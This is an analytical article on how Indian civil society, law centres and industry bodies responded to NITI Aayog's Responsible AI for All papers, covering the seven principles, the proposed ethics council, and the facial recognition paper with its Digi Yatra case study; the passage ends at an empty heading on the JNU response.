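# How civil society, scholars and industry received NITI Aayog's Responsible AI for All papers

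## The papers and the consultations behind them

Responsible AI for All is a series of policy papers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published between 2020 and 2022. The first two papers set out seven principles for building and using AI and a scheme for putting them into practice, and the third applied the principles to facial recognition. NITI Aayog invited public comment on a draft of each paper, and digital-rights groups, university law centres and industry bodies replied in writing. They disagreed most over whether the principles should be binding, a disagreement that stems from NITI Aayog's role as a think tank.

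NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India. India's Union Cabinet created NITI Aayog on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Resolution* (2015) makes the Prime Minister its chairperson and lists 13 objectives, including long-term strategy, advice to central and state governments, research, and the monitoring of government programmes. None of them gives it the power to make rules or to punish anyone for breaking them. In the Indian Economic Service's *NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India)*, three government economists add that it has no basis in statute or the constitution, and that it lost the Planning Commission's influence over money. A ministry, a regulator or Parliament therefore has to impose any mandatory requirement that NITI Aayog recommends.

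The drafts had even less standing. NITI Aayog stated in a disclaimer to both of its 2020 working documents that the content was for discussion only and did not necessarily reflect its own views.

### From strategy to case study

The series began with the 2018 budget speech, in which the Finance Minister asked NITI Aayog to prepare a national AI strategy. NITI Aayog published the strategy as a discussion paper that June. Its *Approach Document for India* (2021) groups the strategy's recommendations under four heads: research, training for workers, wider adoption, and the guidelines for "responsible AI" that became the series.

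The principles draft came first, in July 2020, as a set of slides. NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) starts with cases in which AI had done harm or raised alarm, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that discriminated against women. It sorts the problems into seven "systems considerations", which concern people subject to a particular system's decisions, and two "societal" ones, job losses and malicious psychological profiling. It then lists seven principles and suggests that a research institution look after them.

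By November 2020, NITI Aayog had developed that suggestion into a second working document, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll* (the enforcement draft). The draft proposes a Council for Ethics and Technology that would include experts in computing, law and social science, along with representatives of civil society and industry. The council would have an advisory role, leaving enforcement to existing regulators. Ethics committees would review AI systems that public bodies buy. Private companies would mostly regulate themselves, and compliance would be compulsory only for uses that could cause individuals significant harm.

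NITI Aayog finalised the principles in February 2021 as Part 1 of an "approach document" and the enforcement scheme in August 2021 as Part 2. In the title, "operationalizing" replaced "enforcement". In *Approach Document for India*, NITI Aayog staff members Satish and Syal (2021) kept the council in its advisory role. They recommended regulation in proportion to the likelihood of harm, and said governments might let companies regulate themselves where the risk seemed low. They also wanted responsible AI practices to be mandatory in public procurement and for high-risk AI. NITI Aayog cannot carry out that last recommendation alone.

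NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* paper on facial recognition followed in November 2022. It tests the principles on that single technology, with Digi Yatra, the face-based check-in and boarding programme at Indian airports, as the case study. NITI Aayog reissued it as a research paper dated April 2024.

### The seven principles and constitutional morality

In Part 1 NITI Aayog defined the principles as follows:

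1. **Safety and reliability.** AI should work as intended, with safeguards and with monitoring throughout its life. People who suffer unexpected harm should have access to redress, care and compensation.
2. **Equality.** An AI system must treat people alike when their circumstances are alike in the respects relevant to the decision.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination.** AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, or deepen divisions of religion, race, caste, sex, descent, or place of birth or residence. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to complain.
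4. **Privacy and security.** The data that trains a system should stay private and secure, and only authorised people should have access to it.
5. **Transparency.** Records of a system's design and functioning should be open to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible".
6. **Accountability.** Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system must answer for their actions. They should assess its risks and impact, set up audits and provide a way to complain.
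7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values.** AI should promote such values and should not disturb social harmony between communities.

Many governments and companies had published similar lists by then, but NITI Aayog tied its list to the Indian Constitution. It matched the harms in its case studies with constitutional provisions: Article 14 on equality before the law, Articles 15 and 16 on discrimination, and Article 21 on life and liberty, which courts have interpreted to include rights to privacy and health care. It added Article 38, which directs the state to reduce inequality. NITI Aayog classed all of these as fundamental rights, but Article 38 is a "directive principle", which guides government policy and which no court can enforce.

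Constitutional morality links these articles to an ethics code. It is the Supreme Court's idea that the Constitution's values override prevailing social morality, and it matters most when a majority disapproves of a minority. In *Navtej Johar*, decided in September 2018, the Court decriminalised consensual sex between adults of the same sex and held that popular disapproval could not justify taking away their rights. NITI Aayog reasoned that if constitutional morality is the country's accepted standard, principles for AI should come from the Constitution and the laws made under it. They should also be compatible with international standards.

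Here Part 1 cites *Naz Foundation* beside *Navtej Johar* and wrongly attributes both to the Supreme Court. *Naz Foundation* was a 2009 judgment of the Delhi High Court, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2013 before reversing itself in *Navtej Johar*. The second case is enough to support the argument. In Part 2, Satish and Syal's footnote for the same idea cites a single judgment of 6 September 2018, the date of *Navtej Johar*.

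The principles on equality, non-discrimination and privacy nearly repeat the constitutional rights from which they are derived. The link is looser for "positive human values", which none of the listed articles mentions. Pairing social harmony with constitutional morality is also odd, because a court that protects an unpopular minority may well disturb the harmony of the majority. The constitutional basis does not give the principles legal force. Fundamental rights already bind the state, and they apply much less to private companies.

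### The privacy test and two kinds of facial recognition

In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right and set a test for any intrusion by the state. A law must permit the intrusion, the state must have a legitimate aim, and the intrusion must be proportionate to that aim. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added that there must be safeguards against abuse.

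Suppose a city wants cameras at its railway station to scan every commuter's face to find missing children. The aim is clearly legitimate, but the city would need a law that allows the scanning, and an internal police order would not be enough. It would have to justify scanning thousands of people all day to find a few. Under Justice Kaul's condition, it would also need rules on who may see the images and when to delete them.

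The privacy principle in Part 1 is much narrower than the *Puttaswamy* test. It covers the security of training data and access to it, whereas the test begins with whether the state may collect the data at all. NITI Aayog did refer to *Puttaswamy* in the facial recognition paper, in an annexe on risks to rights.

That paper also relies on a distinction between 1:1 verification and 1:n identification. A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, converts its distinctive features into a mathematical representation, and compares the result with stored images. In 1:1 verification, it makes one comparison to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In 1:n identification, it searches many stored images to find out who someone is. NITI Aayog gave the example of the city of Surat, where police linked live video to a watchlist.

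The difference affects accuracy as well as consent. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10,000 comparisons, a stranger who picks up a locked phone has a one in 10,000 chance of opening it. A search for the same stranger among 100,000 stored faces, at the same setting, will return about ten wrong matches. NITI Aayog noted that image quality also tends to be worse with live cameras, because people who pass them usually do not know about them and do not pose. A phone's owner has agreed to the check and can type a passcode if it fails, whereas police who act on a wrong match may arrest the wrong person.

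### Who helped to write them

NITI Aayog acknowledged outside help in every paper. Its "knowledge partner" for Part 1 was the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, working through its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Part 1 also acknowledges "legal inputs enabled by Microsoft", wording that does not make clear who did the legal work. The Forum was again the partner for Part 2, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, a large Indian law firm, provided the legal inputs. The knowledge partner for the facial recognition paper was the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank in Delhi.

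Two of Vidhi's staff, Arghya Sengupta and Ameen Jauhar, had already reviewed the enforcement draft along with a team from Google, and Jauhar later contributed to the facial recognition paper. Part 1 and Part 2 also acknowledge Google. So two companies with a large commercial interest in AI rules contributed to the principles, while none of the digital-rights groups that later criticised the papers is among the named contributors to Part 1. But NITI Aayog introduced those names with "including", so the list may not be complete.

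### The first complaint

The earliest objection was about procedure. In a letter it publicised on 4 August 2020, SFLC.in, a digital rights legal group, asked NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, to keep the consultation on the principles draft open until at least 29 August. It cited a government policy that, by its account, requires ministries and departments to consult on legislation and policies for 30 days. It is debatable whether that policy covered a think tank's discussion slides, but the practical point was fair because the public had less than two weeks to comment.

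The exact length of the comment period is hard to establish because the sources disagree, and SFLC.in's own pages contradict one another. When it wrote the letter, SFLC.in gave 29 July as the release date and 10 August as the deadline. SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* (2020) gives 30 July and the same deadline. On the page introducing its comments, SFLC.in (2020) gave 21 July for the release and 31 July for the deadline. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020), in *Comments on the Working Document*, also give 21 July for the release, and Deccan Herald's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI* gives June.

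The 21 July release date probably comes from the draft's opening page, which lists it as the date of an expert meeting. *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020), by NITI Aayog's partner the World Economic Forum, places the public release after that meeting, so 29 or 30 July is more likely. The first consultation deadline was most likely 10 August. SFLC.in gave that date while the consultation was still running, and ISAIL (2020), an Indian society for AI and law, also gave it.

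NITI Aayog allowed more time. A November 2020 copy of the draft lists the deadline as 20 August, while SFLC.in's later accounts give 28 August, which suggests two extensions. The later date gave the public 29 or 30 days, nearly everything SFLC.in had asked for, though no source shows that its letter was the reason. The enforcement draft was open for comment longer. NASSCOM, the association of India's technology industry, dated its release to 18 November 2020 in the NASSCOM Community's *NASSCOM submits feedback on working document titled Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible #AIforAll*, and NITI Aayog moved the deadline from 15 December to 15 January.

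SFLC.in also objected that the principles draft said NITI Aayog had consulted experts but did not name them. On 5 August it filed a request under the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand records from public bodies. According to SFLC.in, NITI Aayog replied that there had been two rounds of consultation. The first was a workshop on 13 December 2019, with speakers from Accenture and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the lawyer Pavan Duggal. The second was the online meeting of 21 July 2020, the only one the draft mentions. The World Economic Forum had facilitated both. SFLC.in added that the only civil society organisations present "at the event" were Vidhi and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank. It said this after describing the July meeting and probably meant that one, but the wording could cover either.

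The World Economic Forum publicly mentioned the workshop in its August article, before SFLC.in posted the reply on 11 September. By then comments had been closed for two weeks, so anyone who relied on the reply learned who had shaped the draft too late to mention it in a submission.

NITI Aayog describes a much broader process. In the foreword to Part 1, its vice chairman, Rajiv Kumar, described 15 months of consultation between ministries, with "large-scale global multi-stakeholder" groups, one to one with ethics experts, and with the public. The December workshop took place roughly 15 months before February 2021, so the two accounts are compatible. A fairly small invited group helped form the draft, and everyone else could comment on it afterwards. SFLC.in's complaint applies most strongly to the invited stage. Kumar's description does not resolve it, because the appendices to Part 1 cover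 self-assessment, foreign regulation and transparency tools but do not list who attended or wrote in.

The seven headings and their order stayed the same after the public consultation, but the sentence introducing them changed. In the draft, NITI Aayog based the principles on ensuring that AI "is used beneficially"; in Part 1, it based them on designing AI systems in a way that "enables fundamental rights".

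## Responses to the principles and enforcement drafts, 2020–2021

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian technology policy research organisation, welcomed the constitutional basis of the principles draft. In the CIS submission, Mohandas and colleagues called the draft the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. They wrote that earlier documents on AI and data had "merely paid lip service" to vaguer notions such as "ethical AI". They also thought a strong tradition of rights could set India apart from countries with a more authoritarian approach to technology.

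The distinction matters because courts enforce rights but not ethics. Suppose a state welfare department uses software that wrongly strikes a family off the list for subsidised food. A High Court can overturn the decision and order the department to restore the food if the decision violates the right to equality or to life. If the department has only promised to use AI ethically, the family can do little more than complain to it. The draft gave such families no new protection, but it pointed officials and developers to a standard that judges have interpreted for decades, whereas each company can decide for itself what "ethical" means.

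CIS treated the constitutional basis as a starting point and asked for research on how it would apply to specific uses. A group at Jawaharlal Nehru University later criticised NITI Aayog's reliance on constitutional morality.

### Objections to the principles draft

CIS thought that avoiding harm was too modest a goal. It argued that AI systems must "enable fundamental rights" and should not force people to trade one right for another, for example by making them give up privacy to receive welfare. The new introduction to the principles in Part 1 is so close to CIS's wording that its submission may well have prompted the change.

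Several of CIS's other objections concerned the imbalance of power between officials and the people they make decisions about. NITI Aayog had already accepted in its principles draft, the *Working Document* (2020), that the state would need to explain administrative decisions it makes with AI. CIS replied that an explanation is not enough. A resident may be told clearly why software sent more police patrols to her street and still have no way to stop them. CIS contrasted predictive policing with services that send alerts directly to farmers, who are both the users and the beneficiaries and can ignore bad advice.

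For systems that involve such an imbalance, CIS wanted a person or public body to make the final decision, using the AI's output only as an aid. This safeguard is limited, because the person who decides may be the same official who holds the power. CIS went further on uses that could cause great harm and whose effects nobody can yet predict, saying the government should consider a moratorium until the effects are known. It named policing and judicial functions as examples.

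CIS also objected to the word "user". One of the draft's slides asked whether "users of the AI system" could understand why it had made a decision. With police facial recognition, the user is the officer, not the person whose face the camera scans, so a system that explained its matches only to the police would pass this test.

NITI Aayog's later wording better distinguishes the users of a system from the people it affects. The training plan in the enforcement draft lists "user" and "impacted stakeholder" separately, and only the second group learns about its rights. In Part 2, NITI Aayog asked whether "relevant stakeholders" could understand a decision. But the enforcement draft still confuses the two groups in its model ethics committee, where the holder of the "stakeholder community" seat is to represent "the user community". Read literally, that would allow a police officer to fill the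 seat when the committee reviews a police system.

CIS argued that when the state is involved in a public function, it remains answerable for violations of fundamental rights even if a company does the work. The draft did not explain how this would apply to public-private partnerships. Mohandas and colleagues wanted contracts to state who is liable, how often audits take place, and that companies might have to publish source code if someone challenges an algorithm in court. They added that companies would benefit from knowing their obligations before a project begins. They cited the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a model of a law that holds organisations responsible, but wrongly placed it in New York City when it was a bill in the US Congress.

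SFLC.in, which had separately requested the consultation records, made the more basic complaint that the draft had no road map for legislation and did not tell people what rights or remedies they would have if an AI system harmed them. This is largely correct. NITI Aayog wrote on one slide that legal protection "largely exists" but acknowledged gaps on another. Its list of what "exists today" included the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019, which Parliament had not passed and the government withdrew in 2022. SFLC.in overlooked a self-assessment checklist that includes an instruction for developers to set up a way for people to complain, but an injured person could not rely on that instruction.

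The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), at National Law University Delhi, wanted government uses of AI to meet a higher standard. It sent comments to NITI Aayog in September 2020. Kakkar and Singh wrote that they drew heavily on that submission for *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, CCG's response to the Department of Telecommunications' consultation on a technical framework called the "AI stack". The general arguments in that response are therefore a fair guide to CCG's position, but its complaint about a lack of constitutional principles was about the telecom paper, not NITI Aayog's draft.

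CCG reasoned that when a government uses AI to distribute benefits, carry out surveillance, enforce the law or sentence offenders, a mistake can affect the fundamental rights of a broad cross-section of the population. Kakkar and Singh cited COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They described it as heavily biased against certain racial groups, which its developer disputes. They proposed applying the *Puttaswamy* test to any government use of AI that affects privacy. They also wrote that the government should consult the public before using facial recognition in public places, and should use it, "if at all", only for a particular purpose.

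CCG also addressed the problem of remedies that SFLC.in had raised, proposing an AI ombudsperson or a guided complaints process like the one for right to information requests.

### How the enforcement draft would work

NITI Aayog's *Working Document* on enforcement gave the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology seven tasks. The council would update the principles, support research, develop standards and guidelines, promote access to tools and data, organise training, help regulators coordinate, and represent India in international discussions. None of these tasks involves investigating a complaint or penalising anyone. NITI Aayog modelled the council on advisory bodies in the United Kingdom and Singapore. It pointed to existing regulators for enforcement and listed several in health and finance.

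The strictest checks would apply to public bodies. If a public hospital wanted to buy diagnostic software, an ethics committee would weigh the potential harm against the benefits and recommend whether to approve the purchase. The committee would include experts in AI, medicine, law and social science. It would decide whether the system needed an external audit, make sure patients had an affordable way to complain, keep a record of every review, and remain accountable for the system after the purchase. CIS had asked in August which level of government such committees would belong to, and the draft only partly answers the question. At least one member, the secretary, would come from the buyer's staff, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against conflicts of interest.

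A company that built the same software for private clinics would regulate itself unless the use was high-risk. For high-risk uses, the council would work out requirements with regulators, and the company would either declare compliance or undergo an independent audit. NITI Aayog gave two reasons for starting with self-regulation: private investment in AI was lagging in India, and the risks under Indian conditions were "yet to be fully understood". Uncertainty about the risks is a poor reason to let companies judge them on their own, though it is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early.

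### Rights groups and industry on enforcement

SFLC.in and BSA, critics with very different interests, both noticed that the draft's title refers to enforcement while its text describes an adviser. SFLC.in's *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* warned that, without a law behind it, enforcement would take place in a "regulatory vacuum", and SFLC.in thought the scheme needed legislation. BSA (2021), a lobby group for global software companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, worried that "enforcement mechanisms" implied a new regulator and thought the title should be changed.

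SFLC.in also said that the draft did not explain how the council's role would overlap with those of the central bank, the securities regulator and the proposed data protection authority. NITI Aayog did give the council the job of coordinating regulators, but did not say what would happen if they disagreed.

*Going beyond hashtags*, by the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), lists the four issues IFF raised in its submission: concrete overarching principles, the extent of the council's role, "robust regulation for the private sector", and risk-based restrictions on certain uses of AI. The call for private-sector regulation conflicts with NITI Aayog's preference for self-regulation.

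In *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020), dated 23 November, NASSCOM asked its members to consider whether the proposed council was "necessary at this stage". On 9 December, NITI Aayog staff presented the draft to industry leaders and AI experts at a meeting organised by NASSCOM. In its feedback, submitted on 15 December, NASSCOM instead proposed extra work for the council. According to NASSCOM Community, it said that India had to develop a market of qualified auditors before it could have independent audits of high-risk AI, and suggested that the council concentrate on this. If audits were compulsory and qualified auditors scarce, companies would have to wait or hire unqualified ones.

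NASSCOM also recommended a five-level model of risk from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Kakkar and Singh, who cited the same model, illustrated the levels with examples:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithms in vending machines |
| 2 | Prices that change with demand on shopping sites |
| 3 | Prices set for individual customers |
| 4 | Decisions about who is creditworthy |
| 5 | Lethal autonomous weapons |

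The model has no special regulation at its lowest level and a complete ban at its highest. NASSCOM's account of its feedback does not mention bans, but a model that includes them is closer to IFF's "restrictions" than one might expect from an industry association.

BSA also supported risk-based regulation, but wanted little of it to be binding. It asked NITI Aayog to confine procurement guidelines to "a narrow section of high-risk use cases" or sectors, and not to favour Indian products. It also opposed compulsory data sharing and national standards for AI, which it said would divide the global market and make products more expensive to develop and sell. The argument against national standards is reasonable for methods of measuring a system's error rate, for example, but weaker for discrimination, because a standard written abroad is unlikely to test for caste bias.

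### What changed in Part 2

In Part 2, NITI Aayog kept the general plan of the enforcement draft but changed several details:

| Subject | Enforcement draft, November 2020 | Part 2, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Advisory, with legal, technical, civil society and industry members | Still advisory, with added experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity |
| Public procurement | Ethics committees accountable for keeping systems in line with the principles | Mandatory responsible AI practices, with an expert committee for some projects |
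| Trigger for stricter rules | Potential for significant harm to individuals | Potential to violate fundamental rights, or a high likelihood of harm |
| Compliance in high-risk uses | Self-declaration or independent audit | No specific method |
| Standards | International where possible, local where necessary | Based primarily on Indian conditions, international where goals are shared |
| New legislation | No proposal | Possible "at a relevant stage" |

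The evidence that BSA caused the title to change from "enforcement" to "operationalizing" is thin. The change matches BSA's request, and the timing fits. BSA wrote on 14 January 2021, and in February *Responsible AI* (2021), the text of Part 1, described the coming second part as dealing with "operationalization". But NITI Aayog still wrote of "mechanisms for enforcement" of the principles in the body of Part 2, and the council was already advisory in the draft that BSA criticised. NITI Aayog also did not adopt BSA's position on local standards or on procurement, where it recommended responsible AI practices for all public purchases of AI. BSA's members had other ways to be heard as well. For example, NITI Aayog thanked a Microsoft executive in Part 2.

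NASSCOM was partly successful. NITI Aayog reproduced the German model in an appendix and adopted its central idea, that requirements should become stricter as potential harm increases. But it used broader categories than the model's five levels and did not recommend banning anything. It also did not take up the proposal for a market in auditors, and made external audits one of several optional tools for companies.

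The role of the ethics committees shrank the most between the draft and Part 2. The draft made them "accountable for enforcement of principles" throughout a system's life. In Part 2, NITI Aayog warned against "adding more regulatory layers" to procurement and suggested expert committees only for some projects, depending on how they would use AI. Public bodies would have to follow responsible AI practices, but Part 2 makes no one in particular responsible for checking that they do.

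Other changes favoured the rights groups. A threat to fundamental rights could now make a system subject to stricter rules, which is close to what CCG had argued. NITI Aayog also wrote that procurement documents must address liability for uses of AI that violate the principles, as CIS had wanted for contracts with private partners.

NITI Aayog did not accept CIS's case for a moratorium. It recommended "policy sandboxes and controlled deployments", or supervised trials, for systems whose risks are unclear. CIS would have kept the most dangerous systems out of use until their effects were known, while NITI Aayog would find out by using them on a limited scale. A trial is a sensible way to test software that schedules hospital appointments, but in a trial of predictive policing, the police would still be stopping real people based on the system's output.

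### The argument over binding force

Critics who call the principles non-binding can mean that NITI Aayog cannot make law, which would have been equally true of a much tougher paper. They can also mean that NITI Aayog could have recommended a statute and did not. That was a choice, since it was willing to recommend compulsory measures for public procurement and high-risk AI. On legislation, it said only that new laws "may be needed" as the uses of AI in regulated or high-risk areas mature, and that the council could help to draft them.

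NITI Aayog was cautious because the risks of AI depend on where and how people use it, so a single set of detailed rules would suit almost nobody. Sectoral regulators already had powers and expertise, and another layer of rules might conflict with theirs. The securities regulator's 2019 reporting requirements for AI, issued without waiting for an AI law, suggested that sectoral regulation could work. CCG agreed that sectoral regulators had valuable knowledge, but feared that they would create inconsistent rules and might lack technical expertise.

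However, the objection to uniform rules is not a good argument against a statute, because a statute can also vary its requirements according to risk. NITI Aayog described such a statute in the same document: the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, which would ban a few uses, impose detailed duties on high-risk systems and place few requirements on most others.

Reliance on existing regulators also leaves gaps. Neither the enforcement draft nor Part 2 names a regulator for the police, or one that would deal with software like Amazon's recruitment tool at a private employer. A procurement rule would cover police purchases, but a contract between a police force and its supplier mainly protects those two parties, not a woman whom the police wrongly arrest after a false match. SFLC.in's complaint about remedies is too sweeping when the state is responsible, because she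 could still go to court over her fundamental rights. But she would first have to find out that the police had used the software.

Postponing legislation is hardest to defend for surveillance. Under the *Puttaswamy* test, a police camera network that identifies passers-by needs a law before it can operate, so the government cannot wait for the technology to mature before legislating. IFF continued to press for binding rules and, according to its article in The Wire on MeitY's 2025 guidelines, was among those who asked for binding duties for high-risk AI.

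In Part 2, NITI Aayog noted that the Evidence Act's provisions on electronic records did not cover biometrics or predictive policing algorithms, and suggested amendments or a separate law. Such a law would determine whether prosecutors could use the results in court, but not whether the police could scan people's faces.

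## Responses to the facial recognition paper, 2022

NITI Aayog accepted comments on the draft facial recognition paper until the end of November 2022. NITI Aayog wrote in the paper's introduction that facial recognition should be voluntary, with proper consent, and should "at no time" become mandatory. Efficiency alone would not justify using it. Each use would also have to serve the public interest and be consistent with constitutional morality.

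NITI Aayog divided facial recognition into non-security and security uses. Non-security uses confirm a person's identity so that they can board a plane, enrol at a college or receive a benefit. They rely mostly on 1:1 verification, and people usually agree to them in advance. Security uses, such as criminal investigation, searches for missing people and crowd monitoring, rely mostly on 1:n identification, without the consent of the people scanned. NITI Aayog warned that a mistaken identification in a security setting could lead to "gross violations of a person's right to life and liberty".

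An annexe to the paper lists 17 Indian facial recognition systems, ten of them for policing or monitoring, including systems in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Delhi. NITI Aayog noted that Indian police forces had refused to give details of their systems, citing trade secrets. But it chose to review Digi Yatra, a non-security system, in detail.

NITI Aayog had also helped to develop Digi Yatra, the programme it was reviewing. In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation, the non-profit company that runs the programme, asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the system. NITI Aayog set up an expert committee and launched a competition with several partners, including Amazon Web Services.

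### Digi Yatra and the seven principles

A passenger who joins Digi Yatra stores a digital identity on a phone, and cameras at the airport's checkpoints then verify the passenger's face. Anyone who does not join shows documents to an officer as before. NITI Aayog went through the programme's policy principle by principle:

| Principle | Existing safeguards | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | International standard for face images | An agency to publish standards on bias and errors; better test images for India |
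| Equality | Manual checks if the technology fails; special arrangements for older and disabled passengers | Consent from every adult, instead of from the "head of the family" |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Manual alternative for those who opt out | Keep the alternative permanently; give notices in English and a local language |
| Privacy and security | Identity stored on the phone; travel data deleted 24 hours after departure | Time limits for keeping each type of data; opt-in consent for commercial services |
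| Transparency | Audits by government agencies and "independent teams" | Specify who the teams are; state how likely errors are |
| Accountability | Channel for complaints about airlines and travel agencies | Full complaints process with appeals; duties for outside vendors |
| Positive human values | None listed | Right to withdraw consent if new uses emerge; legal limits on sharing data with security agencies |

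Many of these recommendations are specific enough for an airport to follow. The equality recommendation, for example, would prevent a husband from enrolling his wife's face without asking her.

The review also found a problem with the division between security and non-security uses. Digi Yatra's policy allowed the operator to change the deletion settings "based on security requirements" and to share passenger data with any security agency or government body. Data from a passenger who joined to avoid a queue could therefore be used in a police search. NITI Aayog said that any sharing must satisfy the *Puttaswamy* test, but suggested leaving the detailed rules to a proposed ethics committee.

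Digi Yatra began operating at three airports in December 2022, just after the consultation closed, according to Biometric Update's *Stalking-horse report on facial recognition in Indian airports draws arrows*. This left little time to act on the responses.

### Recommendations for other systems

NITI Aayog also made recommendations for facial recognition in general. It wanted a data protection law as soon as possible, one that would protect people from state agencies, including the police, as well as from companies. All government uses, present and future, would have to pass the *Puttaswamy* test. (Read literally, one sentence in the draft means that applying the test "would fail to align" with responsible AI, which must be a drafting slip.) Bias and transparency would need separate rules, which could be anything from self-regulation to a statute.

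The facial recognition paper called ethics committees "imperative", although Part 2 had made them optional for most projects. It proposed that they set acceptable error rates, provide the first layer of oversight and publish annual reports. Public bodies would assess the risks before inviting bids, describe the problem they wanted to solve instead of asking for a particular product, and publish error rates for different groups of people. Developers would build systems that could explain a match and would withhold a result when confidence was too low. People with complaints could go to an ombudsman, much as CCG had proposed in 2020.

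The draft also says that government bodies should normally disclose the systems they use, but NITI Aayog made an exception for urgent surveillance in response to a critical security threat or a "law-and-order situation". Officials could easily apply that phrase to a protest, where people have the most reason to know whether the police are scanning their faces.

### The Internet Freedom Foundation's response

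Jain's *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper* summarised the response that IFF wrote with Anupam Guha of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Their main objection was that NITI Aayog had not properly addressed police use of facial recognition, which IFF considered the most harmful use. IFF's Project Panoptic, which tracks facial recognition in India, had counted at least 29 projects run by state and city police, in addition to a planned national system.

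IFF also doubted that a data protection law would help. MeitY had published the data protection bill after NITI Aayog released its draft, and clause 18 would let the central government exempt chosen agencies on grounds such as public order. Jain acknowledged that NITI Aayog opposed exemptions of this kind. The objection therefore applies more to the bill than to the paper, but NITI Aayog could guarantee little, because its main legal safeguard depended on a ministry that was already proposing a weaker version.

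IFF called for a blanket ban, arguing that police use would remain harmful even if the government followed every recommendation, because Indian policing is "inherently flawed" and the damage to people's rights is irreversible. On its own, this argument is too broad, since it would also count against fingerprinting and access to phone records. It is stronger when combined with NITI Aayog's own point that faces, unlike fingerprints, can be captured from a distance and in secret.

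IFF distinguished between two kinds of function creep, the reuse of data and the reuse of facial recognition systems themselves. NITI Aayog had discussed the reuse of data, with the example of a man whose photograph moves from a national identity database to another agency's facial recognition system. If that system mistakes someone else for him, he could face monitoring or arrest because of a programme he never joined. NITI Aayog recommended explicit consent for new uses of data. IFF was also worried about the reuse of systems. If a city installs cameras to find missing children and later uses them to identify demonstrators, it may not need to move any old data.

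IFF also criticised NITI Aayog for ignoring emotion recognition, which tries to infer feelings from a face. It called the practice pseudoscience, because expressions do not correspond to emotions in a simple way across individuals and cultures, and asked for a complete ban. NITI Aayog had limited its paper to verification and identification, so emotion recognition was outside its stated scope. But Jain pointed out that the spread of facial recognition provides the large collections of faces that emotion recognition needs.

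For other government uses in public spaces, IFF wanted a framework for deciding case by case which to allow, rather than a ban.

### The airport calculation

IFF expected Digi Yatra to cause delays. Bengaluru's airport handled 94,330 travellers on 21 October 2022, and IFF assumed that facial recognition would fail for 2% of them:

94,330 × 0.02 ≈ 1,886 failures a day

Only the number of travellers in the calculation was observed. IFF thought the real error rate would be higher than 2%, but gave no measurement from an Indian airport. The calculation also assumes that every traveller uses Digi Yatra, although the programme is voluntary and an airport's total normally includes arriving passengers. If half the travellers were departing and a fifth of those used Digi Yatra, the system would have 9,433 users and about 189 failures.

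However, IFF's example has five checkpoints, and the calculation counts only one attempt per person. If each check failed 2% of the time independently, about 9.6% of users would fail at least once, or roughly 906 of the 9,433. The true number would probably be lower, because the same people, such as those with poor reference photographs, would tend to fail repeatedly.

The evidence does not settle the error rate. NITI Aayog cited an audit that tested four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls, with average error rates of 0.5% for men and 3% for women. Those rates make 2% look plausible, but the audit did not test airport gates. In regular tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithms by 2025 failed to match well under 1% of pairs of good-quality photographs of the same person, even at settings that very rarely matched strangers. Glare, movement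 and old identity photographs can make results worse at an airport. Still, NIST's results make it hard to accept IFF's general claim that accuracy outside the laboratory is "extremely low".

The calculation also does not measure the risk of wrongful arrest. A passenger who fails a 1:1 check can show an identity card to an officer and may at worst miss a flight, whereas a false 1:n match can lead the police to an innocent person who does not know about the search. The 2% figure therefore supports an argument about convenience at airports, and IFF needs other evidence for its case against police use.

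IFF also had trouble checking Digi Yatra because NITI Aayog relied on version 7.5 of the programme's policy, which IFF could not find on any official source. IFF used version 5.2, from 2018, instead. NITI Aayog had praised the policy as a model of disclosure for other systems.

### Why errors persist

Jain wrote that facial recognition is "stochastic", meaning that its results depend on probability, and that more training can reduce its errors but never eliminate them. Jain is right that errors will remain, but the explanation is misleading. Training usually involves some randomness, but a finished model will ordinarily give the same score every time it compares the same two images, so it can also repeat the same mistake.

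Facial recognition errors persist because images of two different people can look more alike than two images of the same person. For example, the system may score two photographs of one woman taken ten years apart as less similar than photographs of two sisters. The operator has to choose a score above which the system declares a match. Raising this threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine ones, so no threshold can prevent both kinds of error while such overlaps exist.

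IFF also said that facial recognition systems will always fail when they encounter "new" faces. This is too strong, because the systems routinely compare the faces of people who were not in their training data. They are more likely to fail when the faces or conditions differ greatly from that data.

IFF was more convincing about explanations. NITI Aayog wanted systems to show which parts of a face had contributed to a match. IFF replied that it makes no difference to a police officer arresting an innocent person whether the software focused on the nose or the ears. This information might help an expert find a fault in the software, but it can only explain why two faces look similar, and innocent people sometimes look like suspects.

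### The Jawaharlal Nehru University response

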